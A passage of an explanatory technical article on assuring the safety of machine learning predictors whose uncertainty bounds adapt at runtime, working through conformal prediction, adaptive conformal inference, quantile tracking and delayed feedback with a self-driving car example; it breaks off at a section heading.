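# Safety assurance of machine learning predictors that adapt their uncertainty estimates at runtime

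## What is a predictor that adapts its own uncertainty, and why is it hard to assure?

A predictor is a trained component that estimates a quantity nobody can observe yet, such as a patient's blood sugar in half an hour or a pedestrian's position in two seconds. Many predictors give each estimate an uncertainty bound, which is an interval or region that should contain the true value. Some of these bounds change while the system is in use, which is called runtime adaptation. Software compares earlier predictions with what then happened, and a fixed rule widens the bound when the errors have been large and narrows it when they have been small. The trained model itself does not change. Safety assurance means justifying confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers have to do most of that work before the system goes into service, but an adaptive bound's values are set afterwards.

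### One prediction, from sensor to brake

A self-driving car is travelling through a town. Ten times a second, its cameras and laser scanner locate a woman walking along the kerb, and tracking software joins the positions into a path. A neural network uses that path to predict the point where she will be 2 seconds later. The software then draws a circle around the point, called the uncertainty bound, with a radius of 1.2 m. The planner, which chooses speed and steering, looks for a course that keeps the whole car out of the circle. If it finds one, the car drives on, and if not, the car brakes. The whole sequence repeats with each new measurement. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) calls this kind of cycle a sense-plan-act loop.

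Two seconds later, the car can observe where she actually went. The distance from there to the predicted point is the error score. If it is more than 1.2 m, the prediction was a miss. Coverage is the share of predictions whose bound contained the true value. The designer chooses in advance what share of misses to allow, called the target miss rate α. A miss does not necessarily mean a collision, since she may have stepped away from the road. Because each prediction can be scored only after 2 seconds, the newest 20 predictions are always unscored.

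The radius can be too small or too large. Suppose the side of the car would pass 0.8 m from the predicted point, and the woman ends up 1 m from that point, towards the car. With a radius of 0.5 m, the planner finds no conflict and the car hits her. With 1.2 m, the car brakes in time. With 3 m, it also brakes in time, but it brakes for everybody waiting on the pavement within 3 m of its course too, and a shopping street has many such people. Rueß and Burton note that an emergency stop at the wrong moment can itself cause severe harm. If the radius is large enough, the machine stops moving altogether, which roboticists call the robot freezing problem.

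Developers have faced this conflict on real roads. In March 2018 a test car of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, discarded her tracking history at each change, and kept predicting that she would either stay put or travel along the neighbouring lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as designed, because the developers feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The human operator, who was there to intervene, was looking down until about a second before the crash. The failure was in path prediction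 and braking logic rather than in an uncertainty bound, but the developers had faced the same trade-off between collisions and needless braking as in choosing the radius of a circle.

### Where a fixed radius comes from

Prediction errors have two sources. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Shafaei, Kugele and Osman, 2018) separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which reflects how unfamiliar the model is with an input. A pedestrian who has not decided whether to cross produces aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not settle what he does. Someone on an electric unicycle may produce epistemic uncertainty if the training data contained few examples, and more data would help. The error score is a distance in metres in both cases, so a radius built from error scores covers both kinds of uncertainty, but only to the extent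 that both contributed to the recorded errors.

A bound is calibrated when its coverage matches its label, so calibrated "99%" circles contain the pedestrian 99% of the time. Many pedestrian predictors output their own uncertainty regions, often by assuming a bell curve, but nothing guarantees that these regions are calibrated. According to *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), uncalibrated regions worsen the planning that relies on them.

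Split conformal prediction is a common way to get a calibrated radius, and runtime adaptation starts from this fixed radius. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the procedure. The developer divides the recorded data in two, trains the network on one part only, then runs the trained network on the other part, the calibration set, and records its error scores. With n scores sorted from smallest to largest, the radius is the score in place ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 999 scores and α = 1%, that is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so the radius is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 m, the car draws every circle with a radius of 1.2 m from then on.

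The guarantee comes from ranking the next pedestrian's unknown error among the 999 recorded ones. If the order in which the 1,000 errors occur carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank. It exceeds 1.2 m only if it is among the ten largest, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes explicit that this guarantee does not depend on the quality of the network. A poor network gets a large circle, but the 99% still holds. The method does need enough data, because with α at 1% and fewer than 99 calibration errors, the formula requires a rank beyond the end of the list and there is no finite radius. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* raises this as an objection, since real trajectory datasets are often too small to split into training, calibration and test portions.

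The condition about order is exchangeability, which means that every reordering of a sequence of errors has the same joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without replacement, even though each draw affects the next. Successive errors for a single pedestrian are not exchangeable, because a prediction that was 2 m out a tenth of a second ago is probably about 2 m out now, and shuffling the errors would lose that pattern. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, call the assumption unreasonable for errors that form a time series. The developer of the example car would do better to take the 999 errors from 999 separate encounters.

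*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated car much like this one. It crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and kept clear of circles around their predicted positions. The team computed the radii beforehand from 1,500 calibration trajectories, each of which supplied one error for every time step and look-ahead. They wanted the circles to contain the pedestrians' actual positions throughout a run with 95% probability, so they divided the 5% allowance over 30 time steps. At a sixth of a percent per step, the formula picks the second-largest of the 1,500 errors, which shows how much data a strict target needs. The car violated its safety distance in 1 of 100 test runs, while the theory allows about 5. That is encouraging, but 100 runs are few, and the team departed from their own proof by using,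 for each look-ahead, the smallest radius they had found at any time step.

Even where the guarantee holds, it holds only on average. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes marginal coverage, taken over all cases, from conditional coverage, which concerns the case at hand and is much harder to achieve. If running children make up 5% of encounters, the circles could miss them 15% of the time and everybody else about 0.26% of the time, and the overall miss rate would still be 1%.

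Another difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which the developer measured the errors and those in which the car drives. Shafaei and colleagues give the example of a car that is trained and tested in a country with orderly traffic, then sold in one where traffic is chaotic. The car can also cause a shift itself. Lindemann and colleagues assumed that its movements would not alter how pedestrians walk, but Dixit and colleagues point out that a pedestrian may stop when a machine comes too close. According to *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023), exchangeability is what allows the network's record on the calibration set to apply to future predictions. If a shift breaks exchangeability, the circles stay at 1.2 m, but the miss rate could be 1% or 10%. *CoCoNav* (2026), a paper on robots that move through crowds,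 states that split conformal calibration does not track a changing sequence of errors, whereas adaptive methods update their thresholds as the errors come in.

### Three designs that people confuse

A bound that "changes" can belong to any of three machines, and for an assessor the differences are large.

The simplest such predictor is a frozen model whose error bound varies with the input. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe one version in which a second trained function estimates how large the error is likely to be for each input, and the calibration set supplies a multiplier for that estimate. With a multiplier of 3, an estimate of 0.3 m for an adult walking steadily gives a radius of 0.9 m, and an estimate of 0.8 m for a child beside a ball gives a radius of 2.4 m. The same input always produces the same radius, because both trained functions and the multiplier are fixed at approval.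 Anyone can therefore run the software on an input and see the radius the car would use for it in ten years' time.

Runtime adaptation also keeps the model frozen, but the bound now depends on observed errors as well. In the method of Dixit and colleagues, the software waits until the predicted moment to check whether the region contained the pedestrian, then takes its next radius from a slightly higher or lower place in the list of recent errors. The same child in the same spot might get a circle of 1.2 m on Monday and 1.6 m on Tuesday because of what other pedestrians did in between. The network's weights, the definition of the error score, the target miss rate, and the update rule and its constants are all fixed at approval, but the radius can still change.

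Online learning changes the model's weights. The trajectory predictor in *T4P* (2024) keeps training during use. Once the system has observed the paths that nearby road users actually took, it adjusts the network to reduce its errors on them. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), some methods of this kind retrain only the network's final layer, while others update the parts that represent interactions between road users. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) adjusts a small set of internal scaling parameters, while the car is on the road, in a model that turns sensor input into a driving plan. Approval can fix the starting weights and the training procedure, but both the predictions and their uncertainty bounds can still change, because after an update the network driving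 the car is no longer the one that was tested.

The terminology makes runtime adaptation and online learning harder to tell apart. Papers on adaptive bounds call the step size of the update rule a "learning rate", although the update does not train the network. Dixit and colleagues also ran their case studies with a predictor that refitted itself to incoming data, so those experiments mix the two. Regulators have the same difficulty separating them when they write limits on learning in the vehicle.

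### What the assessor approves

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a claim about the whole system into claims about its parts. For the example car, one of these claims might be that the circle contains the pedestrian in at least 99% of predictions within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the designers built the car for. The 999 error scores are evidence for this claim, which assumes exchangeability. The case also has to describe a fallback, such as slowing to a halt, for when the car can no longer rely on the predictor. An assessor, who is independent of the developer, judges whether the safety case holds. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and the evidence is itself sound, according to *A Subjective Logic-based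 method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026). Herd and Heinemann add that a valid argument can become invalid after release, for instance when the data shift.

If the radius is frozen, the assessor can sort the 999 errors, confirm that the 990th smallest is 1.2 m, and ask whether the streets where those errors occurred resemble the streets where the car will drive. This is already difficult. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) reports that the industry has no consensus on which methods are enough to evaluate a learned function in a safety-critical role.

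With runtime adaptation, the assessor no longer has that number to approve, only a rule for producing bounds that do not exist yet. With one pedestrian always in view, the car would produce 36,000 bounds in an hour, each dependent on errors that had not happened at the time of approval. Two identical cars could leave the factory with circles of 1.2 m, and a month later one could be using 0.9 m in a quiet suburb and the other 1.6 m in a city centre. In certification as Rueß and Burton describe it, specifications are expected to be correct and complete before operation, but here the bound that determines when the car brakes is set while the car is driving.

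The timing makes this worse because the rule widens the circle only after misses. When pedestrians first behave in some new way, the circle is still sized for the old behaviour, and the car issues another 20 circles before the first miss can affect the size. A long run of easy predictions also shrinks the circle, so it may be at its smallest when the car turns into the street beside a school.

This does not make the frozen radius safer. Its assessor knows that the circle will measure 1.2 m but not how often it will miss on unfamiliar roads. An adaptive rule can keep the long-run share of misses near the target, under conditions that vary by method (*CoCoNav* offers a guarantee of this kind), but nobody can state its radius in advance. The long-run share also does not establish whether the circle will contain a particular child on a particular street, so a developer who relies on runtime adaptation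 has to argue that separately.

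## How does a predictor update its bound, and what does the mathematics guarantee?

The oldest rules for updating an uncertainty bound re-estimate the noise in a tracking filter. Newer ones recalibrate on recent errors, change which quantile of the errors they use, or adjust the bound's radius directly. Some come with a short algebraic proof that the share of misses approaches α in the long run, however the errors behave. A car's predictor can meet this guarantee even if its bound fails to cover the same pedestrian for several seconds in a row.

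### Re-estimating the noise in a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter predicts the next measurement of an object, then corrects its estimate when the measurement arrives. It also computes the expected size of its errors from two settings, Q for how irregularly the object moves and R for how noisy the sensor is. A conventional filter keeps both constant, as *Adaptive Kalman-Informed Transformer* (2024) notes. An adaptive filter re-estimates one or both from its recent errors, an approach usually credited to Mehra (1972).

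The error here is the innovation ν, the difference between a measurement and the filter's prediction of it. *ProNet* (2022) gives the most common formulas. The filter averages the squared innovations over the last ξ measurements to get C = (1/ξ) Σ ννᵀ, then sets Q = KCKᵀ, where K is the weight it gives to a new measurement. For R, engineers can use covariance matching, one of four families of methods that *Adaptive Adjustment of Noise Covariance in Kalman Filter for Dynamic State Estimation* (2017) lists. In theory the innovations have covariance HPHᵀ + R, where P is the filter's uncertainty about the object and H converts the object's state into measured quantities. Covariance matching sets this equal to C, which gives R = C − HPHᵀ. If the squared innovations average 0.09 m² in one dimension and the filter's own uncertainty accounts for 0.05 m², the remaining 0.04 m² is sensor noise with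 a standard deviation of 20 cm.

This is a large advantage for the example car because the next measurement arrives after 0.1 seconds, so the filter does not have to wait 2 seconds for the true position. However, innovations measure errors only 0.1 seconds ahead. The software has to extrapolate them to 2 seconds with a model of how people walk, and a woman who is about to turn into the road may produce small innovations until she turns. Converting the spread into a circle requires another assumption. If the errors follow a bell curve with equal spread in every direction, a 99% circle has a radius of 3.03 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 0.4 m gives a radius of 1.21 m. *Autonomous Driving Vehicles Using Adaptive Learning Method for Data Fusion* (2022) adds that the innovations must behave the same way throughout the window. If these assumptions fail, no theorem limits the miss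 rate.

### Recalibrating on a sliding window

The fixed radius of 1.2 m came from split conformal prediction, which took the 990th smallest of 999 recorded errors. The simplest way to make the radius adaptive is to recompute it at every step as the 990th smallest of the 999 most recent errors. At 10 predictions a second with one pedestrian in view, those errors cover the last 100 seconds.

The best length for the list of recent errors, or window, depends on how fast conditions change. In simulations, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) found that coverage drifted from its target when the window was too short, and that the bounds became too wide when it was long enough to include outdated errors. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) derives the best window length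 for smooth, steady drift. Over T predictions, this length grows like T^(2/3) and the coverage error shrinks like T^(−1/3), and no conformal procedure can achieve a better rate. For an hour of driving, or 36,000 predictions, this gives a window of about 1,100 errors and a coverage error of about 3 percentage points, which would be large compared with a target miss rate of 1%. Both figures still have to be multiplied by constants that differ from one series to the next.

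Without an assumption about the drift, a sliding window can fail completely. Suppose the errors grow by 1 mm with each prediction. Every new error is then larger than all 999 in the list, so every prediction misses. While the errors climb from 1.2 m to 5 m, the car's predictions would miss 3,800 times in a row, over more than six minutes. The misses continue because the bound depends only on the list of scores, which always lags slightly behind the current error, and isn't adjusted when a prediction misses.

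### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, fed the misses back into the calculation. Their method, known as ACI, keeps the list of errors but replaces the fixed α in the formula with a working level α(t), which changes after every prediction:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is the step size. The target α never changes. After a miss, the working level falls, so the software takes its next radius from further up the list. After a hit, the level rises slightly, so the next radius comes from a little further down.

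Gibbs and Candès tried the rule on the volatility of 12 stocks, with a target miss rate of 10% and γ = 0.005. They showed four stocks for which a fixed level had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, coverage over any two-year stretch stayed about as close to 90% as it would have if each prediction had an independent 10% chance of missing. Their score divided each error by the volatility the model had forecast, and coverage swung much more widely when they removed that division. The equivalent for the car would be to divide each distance by an estimate of how hard that pedestrian is to predict.

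A step size that suits a 10% target can be far too large for 1%. At 10%, it takes 23 misses in a row to push α(t) below zero. At 1% with the same γ, the first miss moves the bound from about the 990th smallest error to about the 995th, the second moves it to the largest error in the list, and the third takes α(t) below zero, which makes the circle infinite. Each hit then raises α(t) by only 0.00005, so the circle stays infinite for almost ten seconds, and during that time the car has no path that avoids it.

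### Quantile tracking and PID control

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, dispensed with the list and applied the same correction to the radius q itself:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(err(t) − α)

Angelopoulos and colleagues call this quantile tracking. The step size η is a length, for example 0.05 m. With α = 1%, a miss adds 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 m to the radius and a hit removes 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 m. One miss therefore balances 99 hits, and the radius doesn't change overall when exactly 1% of predictions miss. ACI is quantile tracking applied to ranks in a list instead of to a radius in metres. The radius moves by a few centimetres at a time, so it does not become infinite after a handful of misses. When Angelopoulos and colleagues raised the step sizes of both methods in tests on Amazon's share price, both kept coverage very close to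 90%, but ACI did so by frequently issuing infinite intervals.

Developers rarely hold η fixed. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set it to a tenth of the largest recent score, which would be 0.12 m for a car with recent errors up to 1.2 m. The proof for a constant step does not directly cover this choice, so they justify it with a more general theorem.

The full method is structured like a PID controller, a standard engineering device that steers a quantity towards a set value. Its proportional part is quantile tracking. The integral part responds to the total of all past deviations, Σ(err − α), and adjusts the bound more strongly as the total grows. It uses a tangent function, which goes to infinity when the total becomes too large. An infinite bound covers any outcome, so the long-run guarantee holds even if error scores have no upper limit. The third part, the scorecaster, is a separate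 model that predicts the next error score from any data that might help.

The scorecaster can compensate for late information. One test used forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California, made four weeks ahead with a target coverage of 80%. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the official ensemble's intervals missed in 8 of 10 weeks. The PID version missed in 3, because its scorecaster had also learned from errors in other states. But Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that a scorecaster only adds noise when the scores contain no pattern to learn. A scorecaster also complicates approval, since in their electricity-demand test they retrained it every half hour. A car built that way would have a model learning online inside its uncertainty bound, even if the network that predicts the pedestrian stayed frozen.

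### Deriving the long-run guarantee

For quantile tracking the proof needs only one assumption, which is that every error score lies between 0 and some maximum B. The starting radius q(1) should lie in the same range. Adding up the first T updates gives

q(T+1) = q(1) + η Σ(err(t) − α)

and dividing by ηT gives

average miss rate − α = (q(T+1) − q(1)) / (ηT)

The miss rate can therefore be far from α only if the radius has moved far from where it started, and the rule keeps the radius within limits. When the radius is above B, every prediction is a hit, so the next update lowers it. It can get above B only by a single miss from below, which takes it at most η(1 − α) too high. When the radius is below zero the circle is empty, every prediction misses, and the next update raises it. The start and end values therefore differ by at most B + η, and

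|average miss rate − α| ≤ (B + η) / (ηT)

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) states the bound in this form. The argument does not use probability and holds for any sequence of errors between 0 and B, including one that an adversary designed to defeat the rule.

For the example car, let B = 5 m and η = 0.05 m. Then (B + η)/η = 101, so the number of misses never exceeds 1% of predictions by more than 101. After a minute, or 600 predictions, there could be as many as 6 + 101 = 107 misses, a rate of almost 18%. After an hour there could be up to 461, or 1.28%. The guaranteed limit on the difference between the miss rate and 1% falls below 0.1 percentage points only after 101,000 predictions, which takes 2.8 hours with a pedestrian constantly in view. A step of 0.5 m would reduce the 101 extra misses to 11 and the 2.8 hours to 18 minutes, but every miss would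 enlarge the circle by half a metre.

The miss rate also cannot stay far below α, which is awkward for safety because the rule shrinks the circle until misses occur. If a man walks so steadily that every error is 0.3 m, the circle shrinks from 1.2 m to 0.3 m over three minutes without a miss, and then misses begin. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum radius, for example 1.2 m. The minimum can only make the circle larger, so the sum above still limits the number of excess misses, but the miss rate is no longer guaranteed to rise towards α.

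The guarantee no longer holds if the developer caps the radius. Suppose the developer limits the circle to 2 m so that the car can keep moving, and the errors settle at exactly 2 m. At a radius of 2 m the prediction hits, and the circle shrinks by half a millimetre. The next prediction misses, the rule adds almost 5 cm, and the cap cuts the radius back to 2 m. Half of all predictions therefore miss. If the errors were 2.1 m, every prediction would miss. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that ACI also has no guarantee once a developer clips its infinite sets. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) withdraws a long-run theorem from its earlier version, which covered an update confined to a fixed range, and gives a counterexample.

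### When the truth arrives two seconds late

The derivation assumes that the car detects each miss before it issues the next circle, but the example car detects it 20 predictions later. Suppose the circle measures 1.2 m and every error so far has been smaller. The car then turns into a street market where people keep changing direction, and every error rises to 2.0 m.

For the first two seconds, the incoming scores are for predictions made on the old street. These are all hits, so the circle shrinks by a centimetre to 1.19 m while every new prediction misses. The scores for those misses then start to arrive, and each adds 0.0495 m, so it takes 17 of them for the circle to pass 2.0 m. By then, 37 predictions in a row have missed, over 3.7 seconds.

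The circle keeps growing after that, because 20 of those misses still have no score. Each adds 0.0495 m when its score arrives, although the circle is already large enough. The radius peaks at 3.02 m, 5.7 seconds after the change. Each hit then shrinks it by half a millimetre, so it takes almost three and a half minutes to get back to 2.0 m, and during that time the car brakes for people it could safely pass.

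| Update rule after the jump to 2.0 m | Misses in a row | Largest radius | Time to shrink back to 2.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile tracking, η = 0.05 m, truth available at once | 17 | 2.04 m | 8 s |
| Quantile tracking, η = 0.05 m, truth 2 s late | 37 | 3.02 m | 3 min 24 s |
| Quantile tracking, η = 0.5 m, truth 2 s late | 22 | 12 m | 3 min 20 s |
| Sliding window of 999 errors, truth 2 s late | 30 | 2.0 m | no overshoot |

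A larger step cannot bring the run of misses below 20, because no information arrives before then. With a 12 m circle, the car would stop in almost any street. The sliding window handles this jump better than any of the delayed trackers because it needs only ten large errors in its list to move to 2.0 m. However, it would keep the large circle for about 100 seconds after the car had left the market, and it has no protection against steadily growing errors.

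Even if the errors stay at 2.0 m, the radius set by quantile tracking does not settle. Once it shrinks below 2.0 m, the next 21 predictions miss before the first of those misses has any effect, and the misses then push the radius back to about 3 m. This cycle repeats every three and a half minutes, with 21 misses in 2,100 predictions, or exactly 1%. Real errors vary from one prediction to the next, which would blur the pattern, but the example shows that a car can meet its target exactly while people are outside the circle for 2.1 seconds at a stretch.

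### What the long-run share leaves out

The theorem limits the average miss rate over all predictions since the car started, so misses can still cluster within that period. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) therefore also reports the worst deviation over any 100 or 250 consecutive predictions. In the market example, 37 misses give the worst window of 100 predictions a miss rate of at least 37%, but add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the rate over an hour. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes a software package for these methods, notes that long-run calibration does not imply coverage in every local window, or coverage given the situation at the moment of prediction.

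The size of a miss does not affect the update either. A pedestrian who ends up 1 mm outside the circle and one who ends up 3 m outside both count as err = 1 and add 0.0495 m. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their theorem to any loss between 0 and 1, so a developer could make larger misses count for more, and some robotics researchers weight misses by how badly they would affect the robot.

The guarantee also does not ensure that a bound is useful. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a trivial method that meets any coverage target without a predictor, by issuing the largest possible bound for a share 1 − α of the time and an empty one for the rest. In a car that used this method with a 99% target, the bound on a pedestrian's position would be an infinite circle for 99 predictions out of 100 and empty for the other, when the car would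 drive as though the pedestrian did not exist. The miss rate would still be exactly 1%. Ordinary update rules can come close to this behavior. According to *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024), a fixed step size leads to empty or all-inclusive bounds infinitely often, even when the errors are independent draws from one distribution.

Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves that no rule with finite bounds can control every single prediction without an assumption about how conditions may change. The car must issue its circle before it observes where the pedestrian went, and an unforeseen change in that interval can put her anywhere. Any stronger guarantee must therefore average over several predictions or assume something about the world.

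### Stronger guarantees and their conditions

The constant step causes some of the oscillation, which can be reduced by shrinking the step over time. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* proves that the radius then converges to the correct value if the errors are independent and identically distributed, and that the long-run guarantee still holds in a weaker form if they are not. However, a car with a tiny step would adapt too slowly when it reached a street market. Suppose the step starts at 0.05 m and shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.6), one of the rates the theory permits. After an hour, the step is less than a tenth of a millimetre, and increasing the radius from 1.2 m to 2.0 m would take about a quarter of an hour of uninterrupted misses.

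Gui and colleagues show that part of this conflict is unavoidable. Even with a perfect circle, the number of misses varies by chance. If each prediction missed independently with a chance of 1%, an hour would contain 360 misses on average, with a standard deviation of 19. This spread would grow with the square root of driving time, reaching almost 600 misses after 1,000 hours. Quantile tracking always keeps the total within 101 of its target, so it has to offset chance variation by making a correct circle too large or too small. Gui and colleagues prove that a rule can guarantee a gap shrinking like 1/√T without distorting the circle in this way in well-behaved conditions, but that any faster guarantee, such as the 1/T bound derived above, forces such distortion. A tighter long-run guarantee therefore does not imply a better circle at any given moment.

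Strongly adaptive methods address the problem of time windows. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* presents one that runs many copies of an update rule, each starting at a different time, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. A copy that started when the car entered the market uses no data from the quiet street before it. The theory measures performance by regret, the method's total loss minus that of the best fixed radius chosen with hindsight. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls a method strongly adaptive if its regret is close to the best achievable on every interval of a given length, not only over the whole run.

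The loss depends on the size of the error. With α = 1%, it is 0.792 for a circle that is 0.8 m too small and 0.008 for one that is 0.8 m too large. But *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* points out that neither low regret nor coverage implies the other without assumptions about the distribution of errors. Regret is also measured only against a fixed radius, and over an interval of a few seconds the permitted regret can be as large as the loss it is supposed to limit. These methods should therefore recover faster after a change, but they do not guarantee that the circle contains the pedestrian 99% of the time on one particular street.

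The simplest way to handle late feedback is to apply each correction when it arrives, as in the market example. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that the long-run guarantee still holds if every score arrives within D steps, but the terms that depend on the step size are multiplied by D. By the same reasoning, the permitted excess for the car rises from 101 misses to about 121. This small increase understates the effect of the delay, which more than doubled the run of consecutive misses and added a metre to the circle.

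El Halabi and Brandt analyse a way to avoid the overshoot, which is to split the predictions into as many interleaved sequences as there are steps of delay. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) uses the same method. The car would keep 20 separate radii and use each once every 2 seconds, by which time the score of its previous prediction has arrived. Within each sequence there is no delay, so the ordinary proof applies, but the permitted excess grows in proportion to the number of sequences, here to about 2,020 misses. Each radius would also need 17 misses to grow from 1.2 m to 2.0 m, so all 20 would take 340 misses in a row, or 34 seconds. A step of 1 m would cut this to 20 misses, with a peak of 2.19 m. In ordinary driving, though, every chance miss would then enlarge every twentieth circle by a metre, and the planner would have to handle a circle that repeatedly changes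 size.

Whether late scores help depends on how long errors stay similar. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which the dependence between errors fades. For the car, where the delay is 2 seconds, a fading time of 5 seconds gives a ratio of 0.4, and in their simplest model errors 2 seconds apart then have a correlation of 0.67. If the fading time is half a second, the correlation is 0.02 and the score is almost useless for predicting the next error. In their simulations, the ratio explained performance well for this simple kind of dependence, but less well when the errors switched between regimes.

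The system cannot score some predictions because it never observes the outcome. If a pedestrian disappears behind a van, for example, the car cannot check its last 20 predictions of her position. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* allows for missing responses, but its guarantee then applies only to the predictions that the system could score. Pedestrians who vanish from view are unlikely to be a random sample, and may well be the hardest to predict.

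Gibbs and Candès do give a result about individual moments, on the assumption that conditions change according to a stable random process and the list of errors stays fixed. The average squared difference between the miss probability at one step and α is then at most

(L(1 + γ)/γ) × (average change in the ideal level per step) + Lγ/2

where L measures how sensitive the miss probability is to the working level. El Halabi and Brandt extend this to late feedback by measuring the change over the whole delay. A large γ reduces the first term and increases the second, which expresses the choice between quick reaction and stability. The numbers are discouraging for a strict target. Even if conditions never change and L = 1, γ = 0.005 gives 0.0025, whose square root is 5 percentage points. A bound of that size does not rule out a typical miss probability of several times the 1% target.

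Fang makes minimal assumptions and controls averages of the true miss probabilities. Observed misses can understate these probabilities, since a car with a 5% chance of missing at each step may be lucky for a while. Fang's rule therefore adds to the count of misses a statistical margin and a reserve for misses that occur before the rule has adapted, and corrects the level as if all of these had happened. With high probability, the average miss probability since the start then stays below α at every moment, not only in the long run. The rule can also control the average over the most recent predictions, but this makes the bounds wider than necessary. The excess width fades over time if the window grows, but persists if the window has a fixed length, such as the last minute. The method assumes that each true outcome is known before the next prediction.

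Group-wise methods are designed to reach the target coverage within each group that the developer names in advance, such as children, cyclists or people near a crossing, even against an adversary. A simple version gives each group its own radius and its own quantile tracker. If children account for 5% of predictions, their radius needs 20 times as much driving to reach the same precision, so the 2.8 hours computed above become 56. More elaborate methods can handle overlapping groups, such as children and people near a crossing. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that, for its own stricter form of the guarantee, the error on a group with n predictions cannot shrink faster than about 1/√n. Ignoring constants, this is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 predictions and 0.1 points for a million.

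*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) requires for its results that group membership not depend on the bound being issued, which rules out a group such as "pedestrians for whom the car drew a small circle". The car must also recognise the group when it makes the prediction. If it mistakes a child for a short adult, it gives her the circle meant for adults and counts her misses in the adults' record. Situations that nobody listed have no guarantee of their own, and the guarantee for a listed group is again an average over many predictions.

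## How have adaptive bounds performed in driving and robotics experiments?

In published experiments, robots with adaptive bounds have avoided nearly all collisions, and some passed closer to obstacles than robots with other kinds of bounds. But most of the tests were simulations, and none of the studies below tested an adaptive bound in a full-size car on a road. Several count collisions but don't measure coverage, which is what the long-run guarantee is about.

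### Making severe misses count for more

The standard update rules ignore how large a miss is. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace the 0 or 1 that ACI records for each prediction with a loss that depends on harm:

L(t) = err(t) × (1 + β c(t))

Here c(t) is the penalty for breaking a safety limit, from 0 to 1, and β is a weight that the designer chooses. For the example car, the limit could be a gap of half a metre between the car and the pedestrian. A miss that leaves the gap intact adds no penalty and counts as 1, as in ordinary ACI. If the pedestrian comes closer, the loss rises with the intrusion, so the working level α(t) falls further and the circle grows more. Wu and colleagues prove that in the long run the system breaks the limit in at most a share α of steps, and that the average penalty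 is at most α/β. The proof assumes that the controller always has an action that satisfies its constraint, and they suggest emergency braking as one way to ensure this.

The cost-aware rule was tested on four simulated control problems, none of which involves traffic. In one, a small car in a valley receives a higher reward the faster it moves, but must stay within speed and position limits. Its engine slowly weakens, and other disturbances change every five steps. With α = 10%, the car broke the limits in 5.98% of 10,000 steps under ordinary ACI, 5.90% under conformal PID control and 1.53% under the cost-aware rule. The average cost was 0.0038 under ACI and 0.0008 under the cost-aware rule.

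This comparison favors the cost-aware rule because α has a different meaning in each method. Under the new rule, the miss rate plus β times the average cost approaches α. With β = 100 and α = 10%, an average cost of 0.0008 accounts for 8 percentage points, leaving about 2 for misses. The cost-aware bound therefore covered about 98% of outcomes, while ordinary ACI had a target of 90%. A fairer comparison would give ACI a stricter target. With ACI at α = 1%, the car broke the limits in only 0.89% of steps, at an average cost of 0.0002, and did slightly better at its task than with the cost-aware rule at α = 10%. Each figure comes from a single simulated run, so small differences mean little, but a designer might get much of the benefit by choosing a smaller α for ordinary ACI.

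The cost-aware rule's more convincing advantage is faster recovery. In another of the four problems, an oscillator whose behaviour changes abruptly, the rule brought the system back within its limits after one violation, while ordinary ACI allowed ten over the same period. However, that excerpt used α = 50%, which no developer would choose for a car.

### Bounds that are wider on one side

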